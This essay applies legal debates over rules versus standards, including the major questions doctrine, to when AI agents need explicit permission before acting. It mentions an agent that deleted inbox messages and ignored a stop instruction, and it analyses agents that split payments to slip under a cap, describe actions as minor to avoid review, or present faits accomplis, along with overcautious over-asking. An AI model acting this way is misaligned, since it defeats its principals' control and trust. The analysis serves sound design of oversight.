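# Rules versus standards for deciding when AI agents must seek explicit authorization

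## What separates a rule from a standard, and when does an AI agent face the choice?

Lawyers distinguish between rules, whose content is fixed before anyone acts ("drive no faster than 55 miles an hour"), and standards, whose content is settled case by case ("drive at a reasonable speed"). A police officer with a radar gun can apply the speed limit, but deciding whether a speed was reasonable requires judgment about the rain, the traffic and the state of the road. Legal scholars have argued for well over a century about which form works better and where. The people who build AI agents now face the same choice, because an agent that can spend money, delete files, send messages and sign contracts needs some way to tell which actions it may take on a general instruction and which need specific approval.

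An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions in other software. Each action, such as making a payment, is a tool call. The agent's principal is the person or organization it acts for. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, warns that some tool calls, such as sending an email or deleting a file, have side effects that are hard or impossible to reverse.

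### Explicit authorization and inferred authority

An agent can have the means to do something without having permission to do it. A company card, for example, lets an agent buy whatever the card will cover. Bucci and Lu call this the difference between capability and authority in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation. They add that an automated system has no authority except what a principal has granted it.

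Explicit authorization is a principal's specific permission for a particular action or kind of action. Inferred authority is permission that an agent reads into a general instruction that does not name the action. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of 156 short scenarios for testing when agents check with the user, illustrates the difference with two instructions. "Move Project Sync to 3 PM" explicitly authorizes a calendar edit. "Review my calendar for conflicts tomorrow and tell me what you find" does not mention an edit, so an agent that moves the meeting anyway is relying on inferred authority.

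An AI agent has to infer some of its authority, however much its principal spells out. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal study of how the law of agency might apply to AI, observes that an agent's instructions and authority are often, if not always, open to interpretation. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company expects its models to fill in the details of underspecified instructions while carefully controlling side effects. The *Model Spec* also gives an example of this going wrong, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. Bucci and Lu argue that principals must spell out the limits because automated systems do not replicate a human delegate's judgment in interpreting an ambiguity or declining to act. Yet their draft concedes that agents built on language models work out their approach as they go, so nobody can fully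 anticipate the permissions a task will need.

The choice between a rule and a standard arises when an agent could take an action that its instructions arguably cover but do not name. If the agent lacks the tool, there is nothing to decide, and if the principal has named the action, the principal has already settled the question. For the remaining actions, somebody has to decide how the agent will tell which ones require it to ask first.

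### Three answers and two errors

A permission system can answer a proposed tool call in three ways: allow it, ask the principal, or deny it. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has a list for each answer, and the software around the model enforces the lists regardless of what the model concludes. Docker, whose products package and run software, uses the same three lists for its agents but checks them in a different order. Claude Code checks deny, then ask, then allow, and stops at the first match, while Docker checks deny, then allow, then ask. Suppose a programmer allows every command of git, the program that tracks versions of code, but puts "git push", which sends code to a shared server, under ask. Claude Code would ask before a push, while Docker would let it go ahead. Setting a rule in advance therefore includes deciding how its parts combine.

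An agent can ask for a missing fact ("Which of the two final_report.pdf files do you mean?") or for permission ("May I permanently delete this file?"). Only the second is a request for explicit authorization. Pochampally scores the two separately because an agent can be good at one and bad at the other.

An agent can over-ask, seeking permission it doesn't need and wasting the time it was supposed to save, or under-ask, acting without permission it does need. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) opens with an example of under-asking, in which a safety researcher instructed an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

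Calling an agent's choice an error presumes that someone knows the right answer, and people disagree about what it is. Three computer-science students labelled Pochampally's 156 scenarios, choosing among acting, asking permission, asking for a fact and refusing, and all three agreed on 79. Whether an agent asks too much or too little therefore depends on its particular principal, who may not have thought about the case until it came up.

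That may be why people prefer the middle answer, "ask." In Yan's study, participants without a software background set standing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. An ask rule requires the agent to ask but leaves the answer open, so it combines a rule about when to ask with a case-by-case decision about whether to act.

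### Where the distinction comes from

The modern debate owes much to *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (1976) by Duncan Kennedy, a Harvard law professor. Kennedy took from the nineteenth-century German jurist Rudolf von Ihering the idea that legal commands differ in how mechanically an official can apply them. A command at one end of the range tells the official to respond in a set way to a list of easily distinguishable facts. A command at the other end, such as "act in good faith" or "take due care", refers directly to the law's purpose and requires the judge to assess the facts in light of it.

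In Kennedy's lasting account of the trade-off, rules restrain officials from deciding on improper grounds and let people know in advance where they stand, but they fit their purposes imperfectly. Suppose the law aims to bar immature people from making contracts and does so by setting the age of majority at 21. It will allow some immature 30-year-olds to make contracts and bar some mature 18-year-olds. Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when it bars actions that its purpose would allow, and under-inclusive when it allows actions that its purpose would bar. Kennedy did not think a neutral calculation could settle the choice between rules and standards, because he saw preferences for each as tied to rival moral outlooks, individualist and altruist. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, instead treated the choice as a question of costs.

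Kennedy also distinguishes laws meant to stop conduct, such as laws against murder, from formalities, which leave people free to do what they like provided that they do it in a prescribed way. For example, the law ignores certain promises unless they are in writing. A formality makes people think about what they are doing and leaves evidence of what they did. In a permission list, a deny entry works like a law against wrongdoing, while an ask entry is a formality. A manager who requires an agent to ask before any payment above $500 wants to notice such payments, not prevent them. Kennedy points out that every formality burdens the people who must use it, which is the problem with asking too often.

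Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) later narrowed the definition, so that rules and standards differ only in whether the law gets its content before or after people act. The distinction depends on how much people can know in advance, whatever the wording. If everyone knows that a court will follow a recent government study of which substances are dangerous, a vague ban on dangerous substances works almost like a list. This definition suits software better than Kennedy's because we can ask who settled the content of any test an agent applies, and when.

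### An office agent with a company card

Suppose an office agent holds a company card. The office manager tells it to "get our software subscriptions under control" and adds one rule, that it must ask before spending more than $500. The agent looks through the accounts and finds four things it could do. The last column below is a guess at what a sensible manager would say if asked about each case.

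| Possible action | Under the $500 rule | What the manager would probably want |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel an unused $15 plan | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| Renew last year's plan for $600 | Ask | Go ahead |
| Cancel a $400 database plan, which erases customer records | Go ahead | Ask |
| Sign a three-year contract for $30,000 | Ask | Ask |

The rule gets the $15 plan and the big contract right. It is over-inclusive for the renewal, a purchase the company has already made once, and under-inclusive for the database, where the danger has nothing to do with money. Cancelling involves no spending, so a $50 cap would have missed it too. An agent that follows the rule perfectly will still ask too often about the renewal and too little about the customer records. A better model would make the same mistakes because the fault is in the rule.

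### Four designs, from rule to standard

A spending cap comes closest to a pure rule, because the manager sets the number beforehand and anyone who can read an invoice can apply it. Even a cap needs a little interpretation. If the $600 renewal is billed as twelve charges of $50, it exceeds the cap if the cap applies to the total commitment, but not if it applies to each charge.

A list of allowed actions is a rule, even if it has hundreds of entries. The writer names the tool calls the agent may make without asking, perhaps "read invoices" and "cancel plans that nobody has opened for 90 days", and the agent asks about everything else. Kaplow insists that a law's precision is separate from whether it is a rule or a standard. Tax codes, which are rules, are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked what a fair tax would be.

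The irreversibility flag is harder to classify. "Ask before any irreversible step" sounds factual, but so does Kaplow's example of a standard, "do not release hazardous substances into the water supply". A list of the banned substances would be a rule. Without the list, someone has to decide what counts as "hazardous" after the release, and "irreversible" leaves a similar question open. In one of Pochampally's scenarios, the agent can delete a file for good or move it to the Trash, where the user can restore it, but only for 30 days. A cancelled database may be recoverable if the vendor keeps backups and the customer pays for the work. Until someone has settled who must be able to undo the step, at what cost and for how long, the flag is a standard, and the agent has to decide what it covers when it acts.

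Tool makers have tried to settle this in advance. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026), an open protocol for connecting agents to tools, describe yes-or-no flags that a tool's author can attach to it. One flag marks the tool as destructive, and an agent's software can respond by showing a confirmation prompt. If the author omits the flag, the tool counts as destructive by default. For the cases it covers, this is a rule, and it shows how much a rule's content depends on the choices of whoever wrote it. The protocol contrasts "destructive" with "additive". Signing a three-year contract destroys nothing, so a literal-minded author could mark the signing tool as not destructive. The flag also belongs to the tool, not to the particular call, so one mark on "cancel subscription" applies whether the agent is cancelling a $15 plan or the customer database. Another flag, for tools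 that reach outside their own environment, varies in meaning across installations, because "external" may refer to anything beyond the company network or beyond a single machine.

A judgment of significance is at the far end. The manager says "ask before anything significant", and the agent, or a permission classifier (a separate model that reviews a proposed action and allows or blocks it), decides at the time what that covers. Law has similar tests, such as the major questions doctrine, under which American courts look for clear permission from Congress before a government agency decides something of vast importance. Many proposals fall between this and the flag. *Acting with AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for liability when agents cause harm, would require confirmation before any act that is "irreversible, third-party-affecting, financially material, or legally consequential".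 Those criteria give more guidance than "significant" does, so Kaplow would count the test as more rule-like. But a $600 renewal is material to a two-person firm and immaterial to a bank, and the test doesn't set the threshold in advance.

### Four questions for comparing the designs

A rule makes an agent's behaviour easier to predict than a standard does. The manager wants to know, before she leaves for the weekend, what the agent will do without her. With the cap, she can work this out for any invoice, whereas a test of significance leaves her guessing how a model will judge it. OpenAI includes default instructions in the *Model Spec*, even where a model could in theory derive the answers from broader principles, partly because leaving the model to work them out on the fly makes its behaviour less predictable for people.

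Rules and standards also differ in how well they fit their purpose. A rule fits poorly when it stops actions its purpose would allow or allows actions its purpose would stop. The $500 cap gives the right result for two of the four subscriptions. A standard is attractive because it could give the right result for all four, but only if whoever applies it judges significance well.

A well-drawn rule can still fail if an agent can get around it. An agent might split a $600 renewal into two $300 payments without intending any evasion, because it finds that the smaller payments go through. A standard is harder to get around this way because whoever applies it can treat the two payments as a single purchase. But an agent can get around a standard by describing its action so that it sounds minor.

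Finally, the designs differ in who has discretion, meaning the room to choose among outcomes that the test does not settle. With a cap, the manager made the decision when she chose the number, mostly for cases she had not pictured. With a flag, the decision may belong to the author of a tool, who has never heard of her company. With a judgment of significance, it belongs to the agent or the classifier, unless one of them asks the manager, who then decides when the question reaches her. Kennedy worried that a standard lets officials decide on improper grounds, from corruption to political bias, without anyone seeing it. The comparable worry about an agent is that the pull toward finishing the task distorts its view of what counts as significant, and a manager who sees only that no question came cannot tell whether this has happened.

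## When is it cheaper to fix the line in advance than to judge each action?

A rule and a standard can require the same research but differ in who does it and how often. To list the hazardous substances in Kaplow's water-supply example, a lawmaker has to commission studies of which ones are dangerous and in what amounts. A bare ban on "hazardous" releases costs almost nothing to write, but then every factory has to investigate its own waste and predict how a court would classify it, and the court has to investigate too after a spill. In his 1992 article, Kaplow argued that rules usually cost more to create, while standards usually cost more to interpret and apply.

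The lawmaker pays for a rule's research once, whereas the extra costs of a standard recur with every act it governs. A rule therefore suits conduct that is frequent and similar from case to case. Kaplow gives the example of dry-cleaning and automotive fluids. Many small businesses have to dispose of them, and few could work out the effects on their own, so the law should specify the permitted methods in advance. But for a chemical that hardly anyone uses, most of the situations a detailed rule would cover may never arise.

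Kaplow warns against using the number of lawsuits to measure how often a situation arises. A clear rule may lead countless people to comply without anyone going to court, and a busy area of law may consist of freak accidents that no rule could have anticipated. Counting complaints would be the equivalent mistake for an AI agent. A log with no complaints may hold 10,000 nearly identical payments, which is a good reason to write a rule about them. If the log holds 10,000 actions that are all different, a rule for any one of them would hardly ever apply.

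Kaplow's second argument for rules is that people follow them better. A court applying a standard may draw finer distinctions than any rule does, but those distinctions affect behaviour only if people can predict them, and often that isn't worth the effort.

Kaplow credits two earlier analyses with several of these points. Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner, in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), counted the difficulty of getting legislators to agree as one of the costs of a precise rule. A company faces a similar difficulty when its finance and engineering departments have to agree on one spending cap. Colin Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), observed that regulators may care more about their own costs than about the costs to everyone else. That could easily be true of a company that sells agents. The company bears the cost of writing the default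 permissions, while its customers bear the cost of needless questions and accidents, so it may put too little work into the permissions.

### Simplicity, not form, makes a rule fit badly

The office manager's $500 cap stopped a routine $600 renewal and let through a cancellation that would have erased customer records. Kaplow argues that simple laws are crude, but that a rule can be as complicated as its writer likes. On this view, both errors came from the cap's simplicity, not from its being a rule.

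Diver's article considers a regulator worried about ageing airline pilots. The regulator could ground everyone at sixty, which is a simple rule, or ground anyone who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident, which is a standard. It could also publish long tables that combine factors such as age, experience, eyesight and blood pressure. The tables are as much a rule as the age limit, but they would ground far fewer healthy pilots.

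The manager could do the same. Her rule might tell the agent to ask before spending more than $500, except to renew a current plan at last year's price, and to ask before cancelling anything that stores customer data. The rule now gives the result she would want for all four subscriptions. Writing it takes more thought beforehand, and she has to know that one of the plans holds customer data.

Kaplow adds that standards are often applied less carefully than their defenders suppose. In an ordinary negligence case over a modest sum, nobody commissions extensive expert studies, and the court does not weigh every possible factor. A permission classifier that reads only the proposed tool call, and not the vendor's contract, also applies a crude standard.

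However, Korobkin (2000) argues in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* that even complex rules will sometimes miss important facts, because their writers must decide which facts matter before a case arises. For example, the manager's improved rule would let the agent renew a plan at last year's price even if nobody has opened it since spring. She could add an exception for unused plans, but the rule would still miss cases she hasn't thought of.

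In Kaplow's analysis, detailed rules are worth most when the harm varies a lot from one act to the next and the details are easy to learn. It also matters who has to learn them. He describes a complicated set of rules about which roads trucks may use to carry hazardous materials. Most drivers can ignore the rules, and the few who regularly carry such loads will take the trouble to learn them. Software makes detailed rules more practical, since a program can check a payment against 300 conditions nearly as easily as against one. The level of detail is then limited by how many conditions the manager can write and roughly remember.

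### The break-even point

In the simplest version of Kaplow's model, nobody looks up the law before acting. Eric Posner's *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* reduces this version to comparing the one-time cost of making the rule with the cost of judging a case multiplied by the expected number of cases. If making the rule costs more, the legislature should enact a standard.

For agents it makes sense to add the cost of mistakes. Let F be the cost of writing the rule. Let a be the cost of applying a test to one action, and e the average cost, per action, of the mistakes the test makes, counting both over-asking and under-asking. A standard such as "ask before anything significant" takes a few seconds to write, so treat that cost as zero. After N actions the rule has cost F + N(a_rule + e_rule), and the standard has cost N(a_standard + e_standard). The rule is cheaper once

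N > F / [(a_standard + e_standard) − (a_rule + e_rule)]

The bracketed term is the amount the rule saves per action. If it is zero or negative, the savings never cover the rule's cost, so judging each action is cheaper at every volume.

Whether a fixed rule is cheaper depends heavily on who or what judges each action. For illustration, suppose a spending cap costs $2,000 in staff time to write and test, and software can check an action against it for a tenth of a cent. Judging an action costs $2 if a person does it and five cents if a model does.

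| Who judges if there is no rule | Extra cost of the rule's mistakes, per action | Saved by the rule, per action | Actions before the rule pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, at $2 | none | $1.999 | about 1,000 |
| A person, at $2 | $0.06 | $1.939 | about 1,030 |
| A model, at $0.05 | none | $0.049 | about 41,000 |
| A model, at $0.05 | $0.03 | $0.019 | about 105,000 |
| A model, at $0.05 | $0.06 | −$0.011 | never |

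An office that makes 20 such decisions a week would recover the cost of the cap in about a year if a person would otherwise judge each one, or in 39 years if a model would.

If a rule's mistakes cost six cents per action, they hardly matter when judging each action costs $2, but they make the rule more expensive than judgment when judging costs five cents. A cap's mistakes cost six cents per action if it causes only three needless questions per 100 actions, each taking $2 of the manager's time, or lets through one $600 loss per 10,000 actions. The cheaper it is to judge each action, the better a rule must be to be worth writing.

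The relevant volume is the number of actions the rule governs, whoever takes them. If a vendor ships the same cap to 5,000 offices like this one, the cap will govern more than 41,000 actions in about three days. But a shared cap fits each office less well than one written for that office alone, so its mistakes cost more per action. The table shows how quickly that can eliminate the saving.

### Where would the numbers come from?

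Eric Posner doubts that anyone can calculate whether a rule or a standard would be cheaper. The legislature would need to know the cost of making the rule, the cost of judging cases, the chance of harm with and without legal advice, and more. It could commission a study, but deciding whether the study is worth its cost requires another estimate, and so on without end. A study that covered everything would also identify the best law, which the legislature might as well enact as a rule. He adds that courts and legislatures don't seem to calculate this way, and mostly copy what came before.

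Posner does not regard the regress as fatal to economic analysis in general, and it is less troublesome for a company with records. The manager can run a proposed cap over last year's invoices and see which ones it would have stopped. But to learn what the cap's mistakes would have cost, someone has to go through the invoices and mark the right decision for each, and anyone who has done that for a few hundred already has most of what they need to write a better rule. A milder version of Posner's point therefore still holds, because measuring how well a rule would work is largely the same job as writing a good one.

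The manager may also have to pay F more than once. Korobkin gives the example of a safety device that is too expensive to require one year and cheap enough the next. A rule about the device would need rewriting, but a standard requiring "cost-justified" precautions would not. If subscription prices changed so fast that the cap needed another $2,000 of work every year, it would have to cover 41,000 actions a year to cost less than the five-cent model. Kaplow accepts that the prospect of change makes rules less valuable, but not that it makes them worthless. Legislatures regularly revise tax codes, and under a standard people have to guess when its requirements have changed.

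The people being regulated may have information that the regulator lacks. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, consider a regulator that must choose one capital requirement, high or low, for all banks. Each bank knows what a high requirement would cost it, but the regulator has only a rough idea. Under a rule, the regulator must choose without knowing more. If it instead says only that banks must take due care, it can watch how much capital they hold, infer their costs, and then set the requirement.

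Banks that guess too low must then raise more capital at extra expense, and banks that guess too high have wasted money. A bank large enough to influence the outcome may also deliberately raise too little, knowing that the regulator won't insist on late adjustment when it is expensive. The regulator would do better to commit to a rule first. So in this model standards look best when adjustment is cheap, when the regulator is very unsure of the banks' costs, and when no bank is large enough to influence the outcome.

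An agent has an advantage over its principal similar to the banks'. Partway through a task, it has seen contracts and usage records that the manager had not seen when she chose her cap, and a test applied at that point can use them. An agent can also end up in a position like the large bank's. Suppose it moves half the company's records to a new vendor and only then asks to cancel the old one. Refusing would now mean paying to move everything back, so the manager agrees to something she might have refused at the start. This can happen even if nobody designed the agent to do it.

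Kotowski and colleagues assume that the regulator has already paid for its studies and enforces rules perfectly, so their model leaves out the costs that Kaplow counts. The model gives a reason to expect better decisions from a late judgment, which would lower e_standard in the formula.

### How real people respond

Korobkin mainly asks what happens when people subject to a law don't calculate the way economic models assume. A standard leaves them to estimate where the line is, and they estimate in their own favour, so drivers will tend to believe that their own speed is reasonable. In experiments he cites, people who read the same facts of a lawsuit thought the facts favoured whichever side the experimenter had assigned to them. But cautious people will stay well inside a line they can't see. Korobkin does not claim to know which tendency is stronger.

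Rules distort behaviour in a different way. If the law bans noise above 100 decibels at night, an inconsiderate neighbour will play his stereo at 99, next to an open window. Korobkin adds that a *considerate* neighbour may do so too, because he infers from the limit that anything below it is acceptable. Similarly, a $500 cap meant only to set when an agent must ask can easily look like approval for everything under $500.

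Hindsight is another problem for standards. People who know that an accident happened overestimate how predictable it was, so judges who apply a standard afterward tend to condemn conduct that was reasonable at the time. A classifier that rules on a tool call before it runs cannot make this mistake, but the manager can. After an agent erases the customer records, she may decide that the warning signs were obvious and tighten her instructions until the agent asks about everything.

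Korobkin also distinguishes two kinds of standard. One depends on whether an action's benefits outweigh its costs, which takes a lot of work to judge. The other depends on whether the action follows common practice, which someone in the trade may be able to judge more easily than they could learn a complicated rule. "Ask whenever a new employee here would ask" is a standard of the second kind and may be easier to apply than "ask before anything significant", but it works only where people share an understanding of what is normal. The students who labelled Pochampally's scenarios were unanimous on only about half of them, so there may not be much shared practice to rely on yet.

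Korobkin finds that rules suit frequent, uniform cases and standards suit varied ones, while the biases can favour either. He concludes that lawmakers can only weigh these considerations case by case, and notes that this advice is itself a standard.

### If judging costs almost nothing

In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett argue that technology will remove the choice between rules and standards. They expect easier prediction to let lawmakers set a broad goal and have machines turn it into a specific instruction for each person and situation, before the person acts. For example, a car could show its driver the safe speed for the current road and weather. That instruction would be as clear as a speed limit and as suited to the conditions as "drive at a reasonable speed".

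A classifier can judge an AI agent's tool call before it runs. Kaplow noticed the same feature in licensing. When an official must approve an activity before it starts, he wrote, it may not matter whether the law is settled early or late, because the applicant gets the answer in time either way. The remaining choice is whether to decide whole classes of cases at once or to answer the same question repeatedly.

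As the cost of judging an action falls to the cost of checking a rule, the two a terms in the formula cancel, leaving only the cost of mistakes. If the model's mistakes cost less than the rule's, Casey and Niblett are right, and there is no point in writing the rule. But if the model's mistakes cost even one cent more per action, a rule that costs $2,000 to write pays for itself after 200,000 actions, which a widely used agent could reach quickly. Casey and Niblett's conclusion therefore requires prediction to be accurate as well as cheap, and a lower price is not evidence of accuracy.

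Sheppard (2021), in *The Reasonableness Machine*, raises a different doubt, about which reading of a legal standard a machine would apply. The test for negligence in American law asks what a reasonably prudent person would have done. Scholars disagree about what that means, and some readings are much easier to turn into code than others. Sheppard expects people who want to automate the test to favor the easy readings. For example, they might equate reasonable conduct with average conduct because data on average conduct exists, even though this reading is on the fringe of legal opinion. He illustrates why ease of automation is a poor reason to choose a method by noting that we could automate the courts right away if we were willing to settle lawsuits by spinning a wheel of fortune.

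Sheppard allows that better technology may make the mainstream readings feasible again, and language models have since made it far easier to ask a machine an open-ended question. But developers can still be tempted to substitute an easier question. A developer who promises that an agent will ask before doing anything "significant" may find it easier to have the agent ask whenever a tool carries the destructive flag. Users would then be getting a rule they had never read, while the documentation still described a judgment about significance.

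He also argues that automation has a drawback that better machines will not reduce. Jurors who apply the negligence test take part in their own government, and they lose that role when a machine replaces them. An office manager instead loses the occasions when a question would have made her think about what her company was signing. Kennedy saw prompting such thought as a benefit of formalities.

### Which costs fall when a model does the judging?

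Cheap models most obviously cut the cost of judging an action, from dollars to cents in the example, but they also make rules cheaper to write. A model can read a year of invoices, propose a cap with sensible exceptions and test it on old cases. If that cut the cost of writing the rule from $2,000 to $200, the break-even against the five-cent judge would drop from about 41,000 actions to about 4,100. A comparison of rules and judgment therefore has to include both savings.

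Predicting what the agent will do does not become easier for the principal in the same way. In Kaplow's model, the person who has to predict the law is the one about to act, whereas here the principal has to predict what the agent will do. The agent can submit a proposed payment to the classifier and get an answer in a second. A manager leaving for the weekend has no payment to submit yet, so she has to test examples and hope that they resemble the payments that come up and that the classifier would give the same answer twice.

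The formula omits the cost of learning how the judgment works in practice, although Posner's summary of Kaplow includes a similar cost for the legal advice that people buy before they act. The cost of learning grows with the number of principals, not the number of actions. If 100 managers each spend an hour on it, worth $50, the total is $5,000, more than twice the cost of writing the cap. If the cap's mistakes are no worse than the judgment's, the cap is already cheaper before the agents act. Managers who skip the hour have to watch the agent instead, or give it less to do.

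The average cost of mistakes also doesn't show whether they tend to happen together. Korobkin notes that economic analysts often assume judges err unsystematically, some too strict and others too lenient, but many copies of one model may share a blind spot. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of a wrong judgment that costs $60. The expected loss is $600, or six cents an action. If the mistakes are independent, there will be about ten, and they will nearly always cost less than $1,200 in total. If every copy makes the same mistake on the same kind of action, and all 10,000 actions are of one kind, there is a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $600,000 and otherwise no loss. The value of e is the same in both cases. Real agents will be somewhere between these extremes, and where they fall matters to a company that could absorb a $1,200 loss but not a $600,000 one.

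Rules share this defect, since a $500 cap stops every $600 renewal in every office that uses it, but anyone can see that by reading the cap. Korobkin similarly argues that courts' errors in applying a rule tend to be more obvious than their errors in applying a standard, and so easier to correct on appeal. A developer can correct a shared model for every customer at once, which no appeals court can do for its judges, but only after someone finds the mistake.

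## How does the law decide when someone acting for others needs express authority?

Long before software acted for people, lawmakers and judges had to decide when a general instruction to act for someone else was not enough. American law uses both standards and rules. Courts apply a standard to federal agencies, which exercise powers that Congress grants them by statute, and some members of Congress want to add a fixed dollar threshold. The model statute on powers of attorney, the documents by which people appoint someone to manage their affairs, lists acts that the appointee may perform only if the document names them.

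### The major questions doctrine

Congress often grants power in broad words. For example, it told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to base pollution limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction" and left the agency to work out what that system was. Under the major questions doctrine, courts will not read such words as permission for an action of vast economic and political significance. The agency has to point to "clear congressional authorization". An agency may therefore rely on inferred authority until an action is large enough to require something closer to explicit authorization.

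In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a Supreme Court majority used the name "major questions doctrine" for the first time. The EPA had traditionally based its limits on what a plant could do to run more cleanly. In 2015 it set limits for coal plants that their owners could meet only by moving production to gas, wind or solar power. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that the statute's words could, as a matter of definition, cover such a plan, but he rejected it because the agency had found a huge power in a rarely used section of an old statute and because Congress had repeatedly turned down similar schemes.

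A judge using this test first decides whether the question is major, which depends on the size of the action, how new the claimed power is, and what Congress has done about the subject. If it is major, the judge then decides whether the authorization is clear.

In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Biden administration defended its plan to cancel $430 billion of student debt by citing a 2003 law that let the education secretary "waive or modify" student aid rules in an emergency. The Court held that the power to modify rules did not authorize the plan, and added that the major questions doctrine led to the same result.

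The justices disagree about how clearly Congress must authorize an agency's action under the major questions doctrine. Some defenders of the doctrine want a clear and specific statement from Congress. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, concurring in *Biden v. Nebraska*, wrote that Congress need not name the precise action, because the circumstances can also show what it meant. An AI agent's instructions can be ambiguous in the same way. "Get explicit approval first" could mean that the principal must have named the action, or only that anyone who knew the circumstances would see that she had approved it.

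### The tariff decision of 2026

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency "regulate" the "importation" of goods, among other steps against foreign threats. President Trump relied on it to impose tariffs on imports from every U.S. trading partner. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorize tariffs.

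Roberts observed that the president's case rested on two words separated by 16 others, and wrote that they "cannot bear such weight." Applying the doctrine, he noted that no president had used the act to impose a tariff in nearly half a century. When Congress had delegated its tariff power in other statutes, it had used words such as "duty" and set limits, which in one statute are a maximum rate of 15% and a maximum duration of 150 days. The government had cited projections that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion and said that agreements reached because of them could be worth $15 trillion, and Roberts used those figures as evidence that the question was major. Government lawyers will probably describe the stakes of future programs more modestly as a result.

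The government argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes, because they are meant to give a president room to act. Roberts replied by quoting Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote in a 1952 opinion that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies." Letting an AI agent act without asking when a matter is urgent is likely to create a similar problem, because the agent would decide what counts as urgent.

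The decision did little to settle the doctrine. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes a Court split into three camps. Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Barrett joined the parts of Roberts's opinion that relied on the doctrine. Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues agreed that the tariffs were unlawful but thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to reach that result. Congress often gives officials the power to "regulate" something, and the government could not name another statute in which that included the power to tax. Three justices dissented.

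Kagan's approach is also useful outside constitutional law. If an action is not the kind of thing the instruction describes, there is no need to assess how significant it is. An office agent told to review a calendar has no authority to make even a tiny edit to it. A test of significance is needed only for actions that the words could plausibly cover, such as an agent signing a three-year contract after being told to "get our software subscriptions under control".

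### Would a babysitter need to call?

Roberts appealed to common sense, citing Barrett's concurrence in *Nebraska*. Barrett had imagined a parent who hires a babysitter for the weekend, hands over a credit card and says to make sure the kids have fun. The babysitter takes them to an out-of-town amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. Barrett thought the parent's words might literally cover the trip, but that a parent willing to approve something so big would have said so more plainly. She added that the answer could change if the parent had left park tickets on the counter or mentioned a $2,000 budget, or if the babysitter had taken the children on such trips before.

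Barrett's argument is about how people ordinarily use language, so researchers could test it. Tobia, Walters and Slocum (2024), in *Major Questions, Common Sense?*, recruited 500 Americans online and analysed answers from the 475 who passed their attention checks. Participants read about a parent who tells a babysitter, "Use this credit card to make sure the kids have fun this weekend," followed by one of five endings, chosen at random. They said whether the babysitter had followed or violated the instruction and rated how reasonable his response was, from 1 to 7. A later study with 445 people repeated the questions.

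| What the babysitter did | Said he violated the instruction | Same, in the later study | Reasonableness, first study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought pizza and ice cream and rented a movie for everyone | 0% | 0% | 6.84 |
| Played card games and never used the card | 49% | 30% | 5.83 |
| Took the children to the amusement park and a hotel | 8% | 8% | 4.68 |
| Rented a movie that only he watched | 89% | 81% | 3.32 |
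| Hired an entertainer who brought a live alligator to the house | 10% | 21% | 3.12 |

People thought the amusement park trip much less reasonable than the pizza, but 92% said that it followed the instruction. Most said the same of the alligator. They rated a babysitter spending the parent's money on himself as about as unreasonable as the alligator, but most thought that it violated the instruction. Nearly half thought that a babysitter who never used the card had disobeyed, which suggests that an overcautious agent may also be failing to do what it is told.

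Critics objected to the sample and the wording. Josh Blackman, a law professor writing on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, thought a road trip with a hotel stay would need express authorization, though he said a regular nanny might have more latitude. He and another law professor, Ilan Wurman, suggested that parents would answer differently. In the later study, 38% of participants had children, and 7% of those parents called the trip a violation, compared with 8% of all participants.

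Wurman also proposed other questions, and the answers depended on their wording. When Tobia and colleagues asked whether the instruction "authorized" the trip, 85% said yes. When they asked whether an ordinary person would understand it to allow the trip, only 57% said yes. They point out that 57% is still a majority, but it leaves more than four people in ten on Barrett's side.

The survey's design probably led participants to judge the babysitter more favorably. Every version ended with the children having fun, so participants knew the trip had gone well. The questions were also about whether he had obeyed, not whether he should have phoned first. Someone can believe that the trip was within the instruction and still wish he had called. Whether to check first is the more important question for an AI agent, and the survey did not cover it.

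Tobia and colleagues also tested Wurman's claim that high stakes make a text less clear. Participants read about Bob, who remembers that his bank was open on a recent Saturday and plans to deposit money the next day. In some versions, a great deal depended on the deposit. When little was at stake, 95% of participants agreed that Bob knew the bank would be open, compared with 86% when much was at stake. But the stakes made no difference to whether people found the bank's posted policy clear, for any of four policies of varying vagueness.

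If these results carry over to software, a principal should not expect the size of an action alone to narrow her instruction. A manager who wants her agent to ask before big purchases would do better to say so. Defenders of the doctrine believe that size does narrow an instruction, and one contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy argues that people ordinarily expect clearer authorization for broad delegations than for narrow ones. But most of those surveyed did not read the parent's words that way.

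### How big is major?

The Supreme Court has never set a numerical threshold for a major question. It has described the stakes of each case in whatever units were available.

| Case | Words the government relied on | Power it claimed | Stakes the Court cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021) | Regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease | A ban on evictions | Nearly $50 billion |
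| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | "Safe and healthful working conditions" | A workplace vaccine mandate | 84 million Americans |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | "Best system of emission reduction" | A nationwide move away from coal | Billions of dollars in compliance costs |
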